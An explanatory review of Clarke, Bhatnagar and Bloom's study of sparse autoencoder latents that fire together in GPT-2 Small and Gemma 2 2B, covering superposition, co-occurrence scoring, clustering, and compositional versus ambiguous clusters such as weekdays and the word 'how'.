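# Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom on co-occurring latents in sparse autoencoders

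## Why it matters whether latents fire independently

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are called latents, and a typical SAE has thousands. On 20 December 2024 Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom published *Compositionality and Ambiguity* on LessWrong, a web forum where much AI safety research first appears. They asked whether latents fire independently, and what it means when several fire on the same token (the word or piece of a word that a model processes at one step). In both of the small open models they studied, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found groups of latents that fire together more often than they would by chance, especially in small SAEs.

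### Superposition

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Studying these numbers one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and no short description of it helps predict what the model will do.

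The leading explanation is superposition, described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more features than it has neurons, but with some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, or rarely active, because two rare features are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network with five features and two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when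 they were rarely active.

That demonstration used toy networks. Superposition in real language models is still a hypothesis, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition holds, the features are directions, there are more of them than dimensions, and only a few are active on any token. An SAE searches for a set of directions that fits this description. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give the standard form in *Gemma Scope*, their release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, with $n$ entries, into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}$ with $M$ entries, and a decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from it. Written out latent by latent, with $i$ running from 1 to $M$, the two steps are:

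$$f_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_M\mathbf{d}_M.$$

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is often a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The offset $\mathbf{c}$ is the same for every token. Each entry $f_i$ of $\mathbf{f}$ belongs to one latent, which has its own encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, bias $b_i$ and learned direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. A latent fires on a token when $f_i > 0$, and the decoder then adds $f_i \mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction. The SAE's width is its number of latents, $M$, and its L0 is the mean number of latents that fire on a token.

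Training minimises a loss with two parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) write it, in the present notation, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1.$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, so every active latent increases the loss. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each learned direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. The sum of activations can take any value, provided the improvement in reconstruction offsets the penalty, so the LessWrong post is mistaken where it describes training as pushing the sum to 1 or below.

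Unlike ReLU SAEs, those of Lieberum and colleagues give each latent its own learned threshold, which it must pass before it fires (a JumpReLU), and their penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Clarke and colleagues used ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 Small and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same basic design of encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

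This loss favours accurate reconstruction from few latents but does not require those latents to fire independently, so researchers have to check afterwards whether they do.

The loss also doesn't guarantee that a latent matches anything the model itself represents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both the SAE's learned direction and the model's own property. Lieberum and colleagues separated the two by using "latent" for the first, and the LessWrong post follows them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same model and counted the latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They found one in the SAE with 512 latents, three in the one with 4,096, and many more in the one with 16,384. This is feature splitting, in which one general latent is replaced by several specific ones as width grows. The model was the same each time, so the number of base64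 latents cannot simply be the number of base64 features in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that an SAE's list of latents is incomplete and that some latents can be divided further.

### What goes wrong without independence

The number of states a network can be in grows exponentially with the number of its neurons, and nobody can search such a space. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand it unless it breaks up into independent components, "each of which we can understand on its own". If latents are independent, an SAE with 24,576 of them, one of the widths available for GPT-2 Small, needs 24,576 descriptions, which is a lot of work but feasible with software. If a latent's meaning depended on which other latent was active, there would be about 302 million pairs to consider, and even more groups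 of three.

The usual labelling methods assume that latents fire independently. Cunningham and colleagues collected text on which a single latent fires, asked a language model to describe the pattern, and had it use the description to predict the latent's activation on other text. They scored each label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. One label was "legal terms and court case references". The procedure ignores which other latents were firing, so a latent that means one thing alone and another alongside others still gets a single label. Even a long list of such labels does not explain the model. Clarke and colleagues found a latent of this kind among those for days of the week. It looks like a second "Tuesday" latent until it is examined alongside its neighbours.

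"Independent" has two meanings here, and the argument depends on both. Latents are statistically independent if one firing doesn't change the probability that another fires. They are independently interpretable if each latent's label stays true whatever else is active. Latents can be independently interpretable without being statistically independent. For example, a latent for French text and a latent for recipes might fire together constantly on a corpus of French cookery sites, and both labels would still be right. Co-occurrence, when two latents fire on the same token, is therefore a sign of where labels might fail, but someone still has to look at the group of latents to decide whether their labels do fail.

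### Local and compositional codes

Latents can fire together because they represent different properties of the same input. Olah (2023) illustrates this in *Distributed Representations* with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has sixteen units, one for every combination, and a red circle activates only the "red circle" unit. A compositional code has eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a red circle activates "red" and "circle" together.

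The compositional code activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" both for a red circle next to a blue square and for a blue circle next to a red square, so it cannot distinguish the two scenes, while the local code can. But the compositional code needs fewer units, and Olah considers it very good for interpretability, because a person who understands eight parts understands all sixteen combinations. Composition therefore makes a list of labels misleading only when a combination means something its parts do not, as "hot" and "dog" do in "hot dog".

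It is also hard to tell which code a model uses. Olah points out that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, would easily detect "red" in the local code, even though that code has no "red" unit.

An SAE's sparsity penalty can favor one latent for a combination of features over a separate latent for each feature. Suppose the model represents "red" and "circle" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a red circle activates both with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each incurs an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. An SAE with one "red circle" latent, pointing halfway between the two, reconstructs the same vector with a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is about 30% lower. A penalty that counts active latents also favors the combined latent, because only one latent is active instead of two. Till (2024) raised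 this concern in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggesting that the penalty could lead an SAE to learn common combinations instead of the features that make them up.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They built data from two sets of two features, with each example combining one feature from each set, and trained SAEs on a tiny network that stored them. The SAEs learned the pairs regardless of the learning rate or penalty weight. A commenter objected that if features only ever appear in pairs of matching strength, the pairs are the true features of the data, and a co-author agreed for that first dataset. In a more telling version, three quarters of the examples contained a single feature, and the SAEs found the separate features more often, but not reliably.

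This toy case is also unusually favourable to the local code. Two sets of two features make four pairs, so covering every pair takes no more latents than covering every feature. Twenty colours and twenty shapes make 400 pairs from 40 features, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to go back to the separate features as the sets grew. Limited width therefore works against the penalty, which favours a latent for each pair. Clarke and colleagues similarly reason that a small SAE may only have room for separate "red" and "circle" latents, while a larger one has room for a "red circle" latent.

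### The circle of weekdays

Colour and shape can be separated in principle, but the finding that prompted the project concerned features that cannot be separated at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which had circulated since 2024. They challenged the common assumption that every feature lies along a single line.

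Any two lines span a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude planes that just hold two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as the latitude and longitude of a place name might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, at least one of them lower-dimensional, as with dog breeds when each breed has its own direction and a dog has only one breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. Points spaced around a circle are irreducible, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position however the circle is rotated. Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels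 and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, using SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The weekday group ranked ninth out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility.

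A circle might appear in a plot even if the model doesn't use it. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the internal representation of the day to another point on the circle. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer, which is strong evidence that those two models use the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so the experiments don't show what it uses the circle for. Clarke and colleagues later studied weekdays in GPT-2 Small.

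An SAE has to split the circle among several latents, none of which alone contains the order of the days. Engels and colleagues questioned whether single latents are the right units for understanding a model's computation. Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), asking what distinguishes a multi-dimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. He suggested continuity as a test. In a multi-dimensional feature, midnight on Tuesday should fall between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral 7B, where "very late" on a given day lies towards the next day on the circle. Co-occurrence alone cannot answer Olah's question, since both kinds of structure would make latents fire together.

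### How the project began

Matthew Clarke previously worked in cancer research, using computational network models to predict how tumours resist treatment. Clarke took up SAEs in summer 2024, with Bloom as mentor, as a fellow of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. In a talk on 11 October 2024, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke reported that latents co-occur more often than chance even in large SAEs, and that only some of the resulting groups can be understood one latent at a time. The December post draws a milder conclusion on this last point, that latents are "largely independently interpretable".

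To finish the work, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom asked for between $6,400 and $18,800 on the funding platform Manifund, most of it for living costs. Hardik Bhatnagar had already worked with Bloom on *A is for Absorption*, a study of general latents that fail to fire where a more specific latent fires instead. In the request, they started from the result of Engels and colleagues and asked what fraction of latents people might understand better in groups than individually. They also asked whether the low-dimensional spaces that such groups map out are ever a better unit of analysis or intervention than single latents. At that stage they had results only for GPT-2 Small and wanted to repeat them on Gemma. A stretch goal was to intervene on these spaces and see whether the model's behaviour changed, which would have been the most direct evidence on the second question. They report no such interventions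 in the post.

Both questions leave open that the groups may be real structure in the model. In a comment on the funding page, Bloom leans toward seeing them as artifacts of the SAE. Bloom compares SAEs to a microscope that researchers are still perfecting, where they cannot yet tell scratches on the lens from the thing under it, and describes the project as "straightforwardly looking into one of those scratches".

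## How co-occurrence was measured, and how common it is

Clarke and colleagues used existing SAEs. For GPT-2 Small, they used a series for layer 8 of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. The series has seven widths, which double at each step from 768 latents (the number of entries in the activation vector) to 49,152.

Jbloom's training log for the series, in *Jbloom's workspace*, lists the same L1 coefficient (0.00008) and the same 300 million tokens of web text for every width. With the penalty fixed, both L0 and quality could differ between widths. One test of quality replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text, on a scale from 0% (activations deleted) to 100% (activations untouched). The narrowest SAE scores about 90% and the widest of the seven about 98%.

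For Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs. They compared SAEs with different widths and L0 levels at layer 12, and looked for clusters in SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layers 0, 12, 18 and 21.

### Counting joint firings

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom ran text through the model in batches of 4,096 tokens and recorded which latents were active on each token. For GPT-2, they used 500 batches, or 2.048 million tokens, and counted a latent as active only if its activation exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise.

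The activation threshold of 1.5 probably removes about half of all firings. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, which describes an earlier set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, lists a mean of 65.47 latents firing per token at layer 8, with activations that add up to 167.35. The average active latent there has an activation of about 2.6, which is not far above the threshold. *Feature Splitting SAEs*, the release page for the width series, describes its training method as identical to that of the earlier set, but Clarke and colleagues count only about 30 active latents per token in the wider SAEs.

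*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) argues against a single threshold for all latents because their maximum activations vary widely, so one latent might never pass a given value while another almost always does. It counts a latent as active above 20% of its own maximum. *MetaSAEs* (2026) also gives each latent its own threshold, calibrated on five million tokens. With a fixed threshold, a latent whose activations are always weak is left out of the count, along with every pair it belongs to.

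### Scoring a pair

If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens and latent $j$ on a share $p_j$, and they fire independently, they should fire together on a share $p_i p_j$. Suppose two latents each fire on 10,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. If they were independent, they would fire together on about 1% of 1% of the tokens, which is 100. If they fire together on 4,000, that is 40 times the expected number.

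Raw counts are a poor way to rank pairs, because a few latents fire on very many tokens and therefore co-occur with almost everything. Clarke and colleagues scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire ($n_{ij}$) divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}.$$

In the example, at least one of the two latents fires on 10,000 + 10,000 − 4,000 = 16,000 tokens, so the score is 4,000 / 16,000 = 0.25. If the two fired independently, the score would be about 0.005.

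If a latent fires on 500,000 tokens, including all 10,000 on which a rarer latent fires, the pair scores only 10,000 / 500,000 = 0.02, even though the rarer latent never fires without the frequent one. No pair can score higher than the rarer latent's count divided by the more frequent latent's count, so the method favours latents of similar frequency. Clarke and colleagues partly intended this, because they wanted to discount pairs in which one latent fires on all of the other's tokens and many more. But the score also hides the relation between a general latent and a specific one, such as "animal" and "dog", if the general one is much more common. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a blunter method, dropping every latent that fires on more than 1% of tokens.

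Jaccard similarity also makes no allowance for chance. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens will fire together on a quarter of them and score 0.33, more than the strongly linked pair in the first example. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, subtracts the joint firings that independence predicts:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}.$$

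Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both latents fire. The two scores rank the same invented pairs differently:

| Pair, over 1,000,000 tokens | Firings of each | Expected together | Observed together | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare latents, linked | 10,000 and 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Rare latent inside a frequent one | 10,000 and 500,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
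| Two frequent latents, unrelated | 500,000 and 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Two rare latents, never together | 10,000 and 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried both scores and three others on a Gemma 2 2B SAE. They grouped the latents by each score and checked how well the groups matched the latents' directions, which the scores do not use. Phi gave the best match. Li and colleagues counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, so their groups were much broader than those of Clarke and colleagues. Counting by block separates code and mathematics from English prose, for example, while counting by single token picks out latents that respond to the same word.

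The last row of the table shows another limit. Latents that never fire together score 0 and unrelated rare latents score 0.005, so Jaccard similarity barely distinguishes avoidance from independence. Seven latents that each fired on a different day of the week would have no links to each other, though they clearly belong together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, address this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if not, and fit

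$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} K_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $K_{ij}$ is positive if two latents fire together more often than their own rates and the other latents would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues compared five scores on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three groups most cleanly. The test was small and did not include Jaccard similarity.

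### From pairs to clusters

Clarke and colleagues then built a graph in which each latent is a point and each link is weighted by the pair's Jaccard similarity. Most latents had weak links to many others, so they removed every link below a cut-off, which they chose by binary search. If the largest connected group had more than 200 latents, they raised the cut-off; otherwise they lowered it, narrowing the range each time. Many latents ended up with no links, and Clarke and colleagues call these isolated. The remaining groups of two or more are the clusters, which they then examined with example texts and principal component analysis, a way of plotting many-dimensional data along its main directions of variation.

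Two latents can belong to the same cluster without ever firing together, if a chain of links connects them. So the weekday latents could still form a cluster if some other latent fired with each of them.

For Gemma, Clarke and colleagues ignored all firings on the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Every text opens with the same start token, and because nothing comes before it, the model's activations on it are always the same and the same latents fire together. These joint firings had forced the search to a very high cut-off. The GPT-2 SAEs did not have this problem because their training data left out the start token.

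Earlier projects had also built graphs from latents that fire together. Balcells and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, among other measures, on SAEs for GPT-2 Small, but they linked latents in neighbouring layers to trace how a property passes through the model. They set every score below a fixed cut-off of 0.1 to zero. Another project, which Clarke and colleagues cite, linked latents by the correlation between their attribution scores, which estimate how much each latent contributes to a particular answer. It tested whether suppressing linked latents together harmed the model's answers more than suppressing unlinked ones, and found no clear difference.

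A limit of 200 latents keeps clusters small enough to inspect, but it does not test whether a link is stronger than chance would produce. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* describes a test that repeats the measurement on new samples, compares how often each link reappears with the results of null trials, and limits the expected share of false links to 10%. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 57,047 links passed.

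### What changes with width

In both models, some pairs of latents fire together more often than they would if they fired independently, and many fire together much less often. The low counts are partly unavoidable, because 30 active latents always make 435 pairs. If some pairs fire together more often than expected, others must do so less often, unless the number of active latents varies a lot between tokens. The high counts are more informative. Clarke and colleagues found them in both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so neither design alone can be responsible.

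As SAEs get wider, pairs of latents fire together steadily less often, and pairs that exceed the predicted rate become less common. Clusters also get smaller, most clearly when the average excludes isolated latents. The share of latents in any cluster falls, then levels off. In GPT-2 Small, the mean number of active latents per token rises with width but settles near 30, which is about 0.12% of the latents at a width of 24,576 and 0.06% at 49,152. Among Gemma SAEs of the same width, those with lower L0 have smaller clusters.

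Clarke and colleagues plot the share of latents in clusters but don't give an overall percentage. In their funding request, they asked how many latents are better understood in groups than individually. An exact percentage would not answer this, because latents in a cluster can still be independently interpretable.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom also recalculated L0 by counting each cluster as a single unit, active whenever any of its latents is active. In Gemma the result closely matched the ordinary L0. If isolated latents count as units of one, this suggests that the latents active on a typical token mostly belong to different clusters or to none. If ten of 80 active latents belonged to one cluster, for instance, the count would drop from 80 to 71.

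### How much of the trend is arithmetic

The fall in raw co-occurrence provides little evidence about whether latents fire independently. Clarke and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the definition of L0. In an SAE with width $M$ and an L0 of $k$, the average latent fires on a share $k/M$ of tokens, so two average latents that fire independently would co-occur on about $k^2/M^2$ of tokens. If L0 stays the same, doubling the width cuts that rate to a quarter.

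Suppose exactly 30 latents fire on every token. The 2.048 million tokens then contain about 891 million joint firings, whatever the width. With 24,576 latents there are 302 million pairs, so each pair averages about three joint firings. With 49,152 latents there are 1.2 billion pairs, and the average falls to about 0.7. These averages are the same whether or not the latents are independent, so detecting a change in independence requires comparing each pair with its predicted rate.

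In wide SAEs that comparison is noisy. If independence predicts 0.7 joint firings for a pair, the actual count must still be a whole number, so even an independent pair will appear above or below the prediction. Balcells and colleagues found that with two million tokens, at least 96% of the pairs they checked between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and they warn that similarities based on so few cases may be spurious. They used ten million tokens for their own graphs, which reduced the figure to 86%.

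This problem does not affect the narrowest SAE, whose 294,528 pairs of latents would average more than 300 joint firings each even if only ten latents fired per token. Large surpluses there are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Noise would also weaken the reported trend, because it creates false surpluses mainly in the wide SAEs, where Clarke and colleagues found surpluses less common.

The share of pairs that co-occur more often than predicted can fall without latents becoming more independent. Each doubling of the width gives every latent twice as many possible partners. If each latent kept the same number of strong partners, that share would halve even though no latent had become easier to interpret alone.

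The share of latents in clusters avoids this difficulty because it counts latents instead of pairs, but it depends on a cut-off that the search sets separately for each SAE. Clusters might shrink because latents have fewer strong links or because the cut-off is stricter. The limit of 200 could also produce some of the fall in the share of clustered latents, since it allows a single group to hold 26% of the latents in the narrowest SAE but only 0.4% in the widest. Clarke and colleagues do not separate these effects.

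Gemma SAEs of equal width have the same number of latent pairs, but differences in L0 still affect the comparison. The layer 12 SAEs with about 16,000 latents range in L0 from 22 to 445, and the expected co-occurrence rate for an average pair is about 400 times higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. A better measure for both comparisons would be the number of partners each latent has above a baseline with the same noise, made by shuffling each latent's firings across tokens.

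## What the clusters encode: combinations and ambiguous words

Counting joint firings identifies groups of latents but gives no information about what a group responds to. To find out, Clarke and colleagues searched the training text for tokens that activate a cluster and recorded the activations of its latents alone. In a cluster with $k$ latents, each token becomes a vector $\mathbf{a} = (f_1, \dots, f_k)$. If $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average over $N$ tokens, the main directions of variation in principal component analysis (PCA) are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

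$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}})(\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}})^\top.$$

Plotting the tokens along two or three of these directions gives a map of the cluster, and reading the text that each region's tokens come from suggests what the latents encode.

Clarke and colleagues chose their examples by hand. In Gemma, they looked through plots of clusters with five to seven latents and picked out interpretable ones, and they call this search non-exhaustive. The examples therefore show that such clusters exist, but not how common they are. Gemma's clusters were generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's, and the most active latents on a token were more often outside the cluster than in GPT-2. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* provides some evidence that related latents group together even without hand-picking. It describes graphs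 of Gemma Scope latents, built by a different method, in which many neighbourhoods link latents with related meanings.

The plots also ignore the latents' learned directions. Two latents with almost the same direction get perpendicular axes, just as two unrelated latents do. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of plotting days and colours, and found that projecting the model's activations onto the space spanned by the latents' directions gave the most faithful picture, rather than using the latents' activations as coordinates.

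### Days of the week

The weekday cluster comes from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small and has eight latents. Seven each fire on a different day. The eighth co-occurs with all seven, linking them in an arrangement called a hub and spokes. On Neuronpedia, a website that shows the text on which each latent fires most strongly, the hub looks like a second "Tuesday" latent.

The hub also helps represent weekday tokens that have no leading space, which GPT-2 treats as separate from those with one. In the PCA plot, the weekday tokens form concentric rings, with leading-space tokens on the outer and inner rings and the others on the middle ring. For a token on the middle ring, such as "Friday" without a space, the hub and the latent for that day fire together, each at roughly half the strength the day latent has alone. Two latents at half strength incur the same L1 penalty as one at full strength, so training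 does not discourage this split.

This code is compositional because eight latents cover all 14 combinations of the seven days with or without a space. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern for months, although the latent for May was isolated. Other hubs in layer 0 separate "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, "-ist" from "-ism", and "German" from "Germans". Bhalla and colleagues found a similar division for years in Llama 3.1 8B, where some latents fire on years ending in a particular digit and others carry information about the decade.

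Each of the day-of-the-week latents fires more strongly on " Friday" than on " Fri", and Clarke and colleagues suggest that the strength of firing may encode certainty. But at layer 0 these SAEs read the residual stream before the model has processed any context, when it contains only the token and its position. Any certainty would therefore concern how closely the token resembles the name of a day, not what the sentence means.

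The day latents also form a ring in calendar order, much like the circle that Engels and colleagues found. The order is unlikely to be luck, since seven days can go around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections. It probably comes from small differences in activation, such as a latent firing weakly on neighbouring days. If each latent fired only on its own day, and always equally strongly, the seven groups of points would all be the same distance apart, so they would have no natural order.

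The points between days on such a ring may not mean anything, though. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B without an SAE. When they moved the representation of a day steadily around the ring at an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They also measured the hour the model predicted after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day up to halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than two minutes, while a push of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

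These results weaken the earlier evidence that a late hour lies towards the next day on the circle. They suggest that the model represents the days as seven separate states. If so, one latent per day is a reasonable description.

### Amounts and positions

The weekday hub marks a yes-or-no property, but latents can also combine by degree. A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts, such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". A hub latent fires in every case, and the spokes fire for particular amounts. Clarke and colleagues grouped the example texts by wording and averaged each latent's activation in each group.

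The relative strength of two of the spokes varied with the amount described. The "some of" latent fired more strongly than the "all of" latent for "many of", but less strongly for "almost all of". Someone who knew only the two labels could have predicted this, so here the combination means what its parts suggest. It is unclear how Clarke and colleagues separated these phrases, because the grouping code in the post's appendix puts "many of", "most of" and "almost all of" into a single group.

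This cluster comes from an SAE with an L0 of about 80. An SAE with the same width and layer but an L0 of 22 has a similar cluster of five latents, whose categories are more distinct and less compositional. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the degree of composition must depend at least partly on the SAE.

In a third example, five latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small fire on the random-looking characters at the end of social media links, such as "e2zNEIdX". One fires mainly on lower-case letters. The others fire on different sections of the string, and the plot separates characters by their distance from the start of the string. The strings are about ten characters long, so the latents may together encode a character's position. Clarke and colleagues did not test how accurately a classifier could recover the position from the latents.

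In these examples, adding a property adds a latent or shifts the balance between latents, but SAEs do not behave this way in general. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) started with phrases such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents switched off, whereas all of them would have stayed active if latents simply added up. The share that switched off grew with the number of adjectives, and this trend was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A set of labels that describes "shovel" may therefore fit "yellow shovel" badly.

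### Words with several uses

Other clusters form around a single word with several uses. These examples come from deeper layers, which fits the finding in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) that deeper layers help distinguish a word's meanings.

The main example is a cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that fire mostly on "how". Its plot has three corners, for questions, manner and degree. Questions and degree each have one main latent, while manner activates two. Clarke and colleagues print ten examples for each corner:

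| Use of "how" | Example | What comes before it in the ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How did you guys meet?" | Always the start of a sentence, so "How" has a capital |
| Manner | "guidelines on how doctors can ethically use" | Always a preposition, such as "on" or "about" |
| Degree | "it shows just how difficult this issue is" | "Just" in six; "realize", "believe" or "no idea" in four |

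GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations on "how" cannot depend on the words that follow. The latents may be responding to the preceding words instead of the grammatical use, which fits some of the examples better. "Conclusions about how much wetland methane" appears under manner, although it concerns an amount. Several of the questions, such as "How important are early", are about degree. The two explanations overlap, since the preceding words are also the model's best evidence about the use.

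Between the corners, activation spreads over several latents. Most of it goes to the latents for the two corners on either side, and the others fire weakly. For example, the phrase "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, falls between two corners.

A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma behaves similarly on possessive apostrophes. According to Clarke and colleagues, its three corners correspond to named people or groups, generic people, and things. Between one corner and another, the first latent weakens roughly linearly as the second strengthens.

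The two corners about people also have a simpler possible explanation. The latents could be separating spellings as much as kinds of owner. All eight printed examples for generic people, such as "plaintiffs' burden", have a bare apostrophe after an "s", and in two of them the apostrophe follows a surname, Jones or Majors. All eight for named people have an apostrophe followed by "s", including "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals", which don't name anyone. Also, few of these phrases are ambiguous in context, even if a word in them has several uses in the language.

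### Does shared activation mean uncertainty?

Clarke and colleagues suggest that activation spread over several "how" latents may represent uncertainty in the model, but the activations alone cannot establish that. "Many of" also activates two latents at once, and they interpret that mixture as an amount between "some" and "all", not as uncertainty about which one applies. The activation pattern is similar in both clusters, and the interpretations differ because of what the text means.

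If GPT-2 is uncertain whether "how" begins a question or introduces a degree, its next-token probabilities should also be split between words like "did" and words like "difficult", and the split should vary with how strongly the latents for each reading activate. Clarke and colleagues did not check this.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a related test on Gemma 2 9B, grouping latents by direction and selecting 13 groups whose combined activity fitted a shape with three or four corners. A token's position in the shape gives one weight for each corner, and the weights add up to 1, like the probabilities of three or four alternatives. But the same shape can arise from tiling, where each latent covers its own region of some shared property and there is no real mixing. In that case, the best single latent should predict the next token as well as the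 weights do.

To separate the two explanations, Levinson predicted the log-probabilities of 50 next tokens from the weights and then from each latent alone. Each group was tested on one set of samples near the corners and another from the interior. The weights gave significantly better predictions on at least one set in five of the 13 groups, and in none of three random groups used for comparison. Even in those five, the weights may have predicted better only because they combine more information than any one latent carries. The other eight groups failed the test, so a plot with mixtures between its corners is weak evidence of uncertainty.

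Gupta and colleagues tested how doubt between two weekdays appears in a model's activations. They wrote prompts that divided an event between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured each. When the two days were evenly balanced, the activations lay 21–27% closer to the centre of the ring than when the wording clearly indicated one day. They still lined up with one of the two days instead of moving between them. If each day had its own latent, this would probably appear as a single latent firing more weakly rather than two firing together.

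That result fits better with the idea that a latent's strength reflects certainty than with the idea that shared activation reflects uncertainty. Shared activation could still reflect uncertainty for "how", because choosing between two days named in a sentence is a different problem from working out a word's grammar.

### Telling the two kinds apart by their graphs

Clarke later suggested that the shape of a cluster's co-occurrence graph might distinguish composition from ambiguity. Composition seemed to correspond to a hub with spokes, and ambiguity to a nearly complete graph, in which almost every latent is linked to every other.

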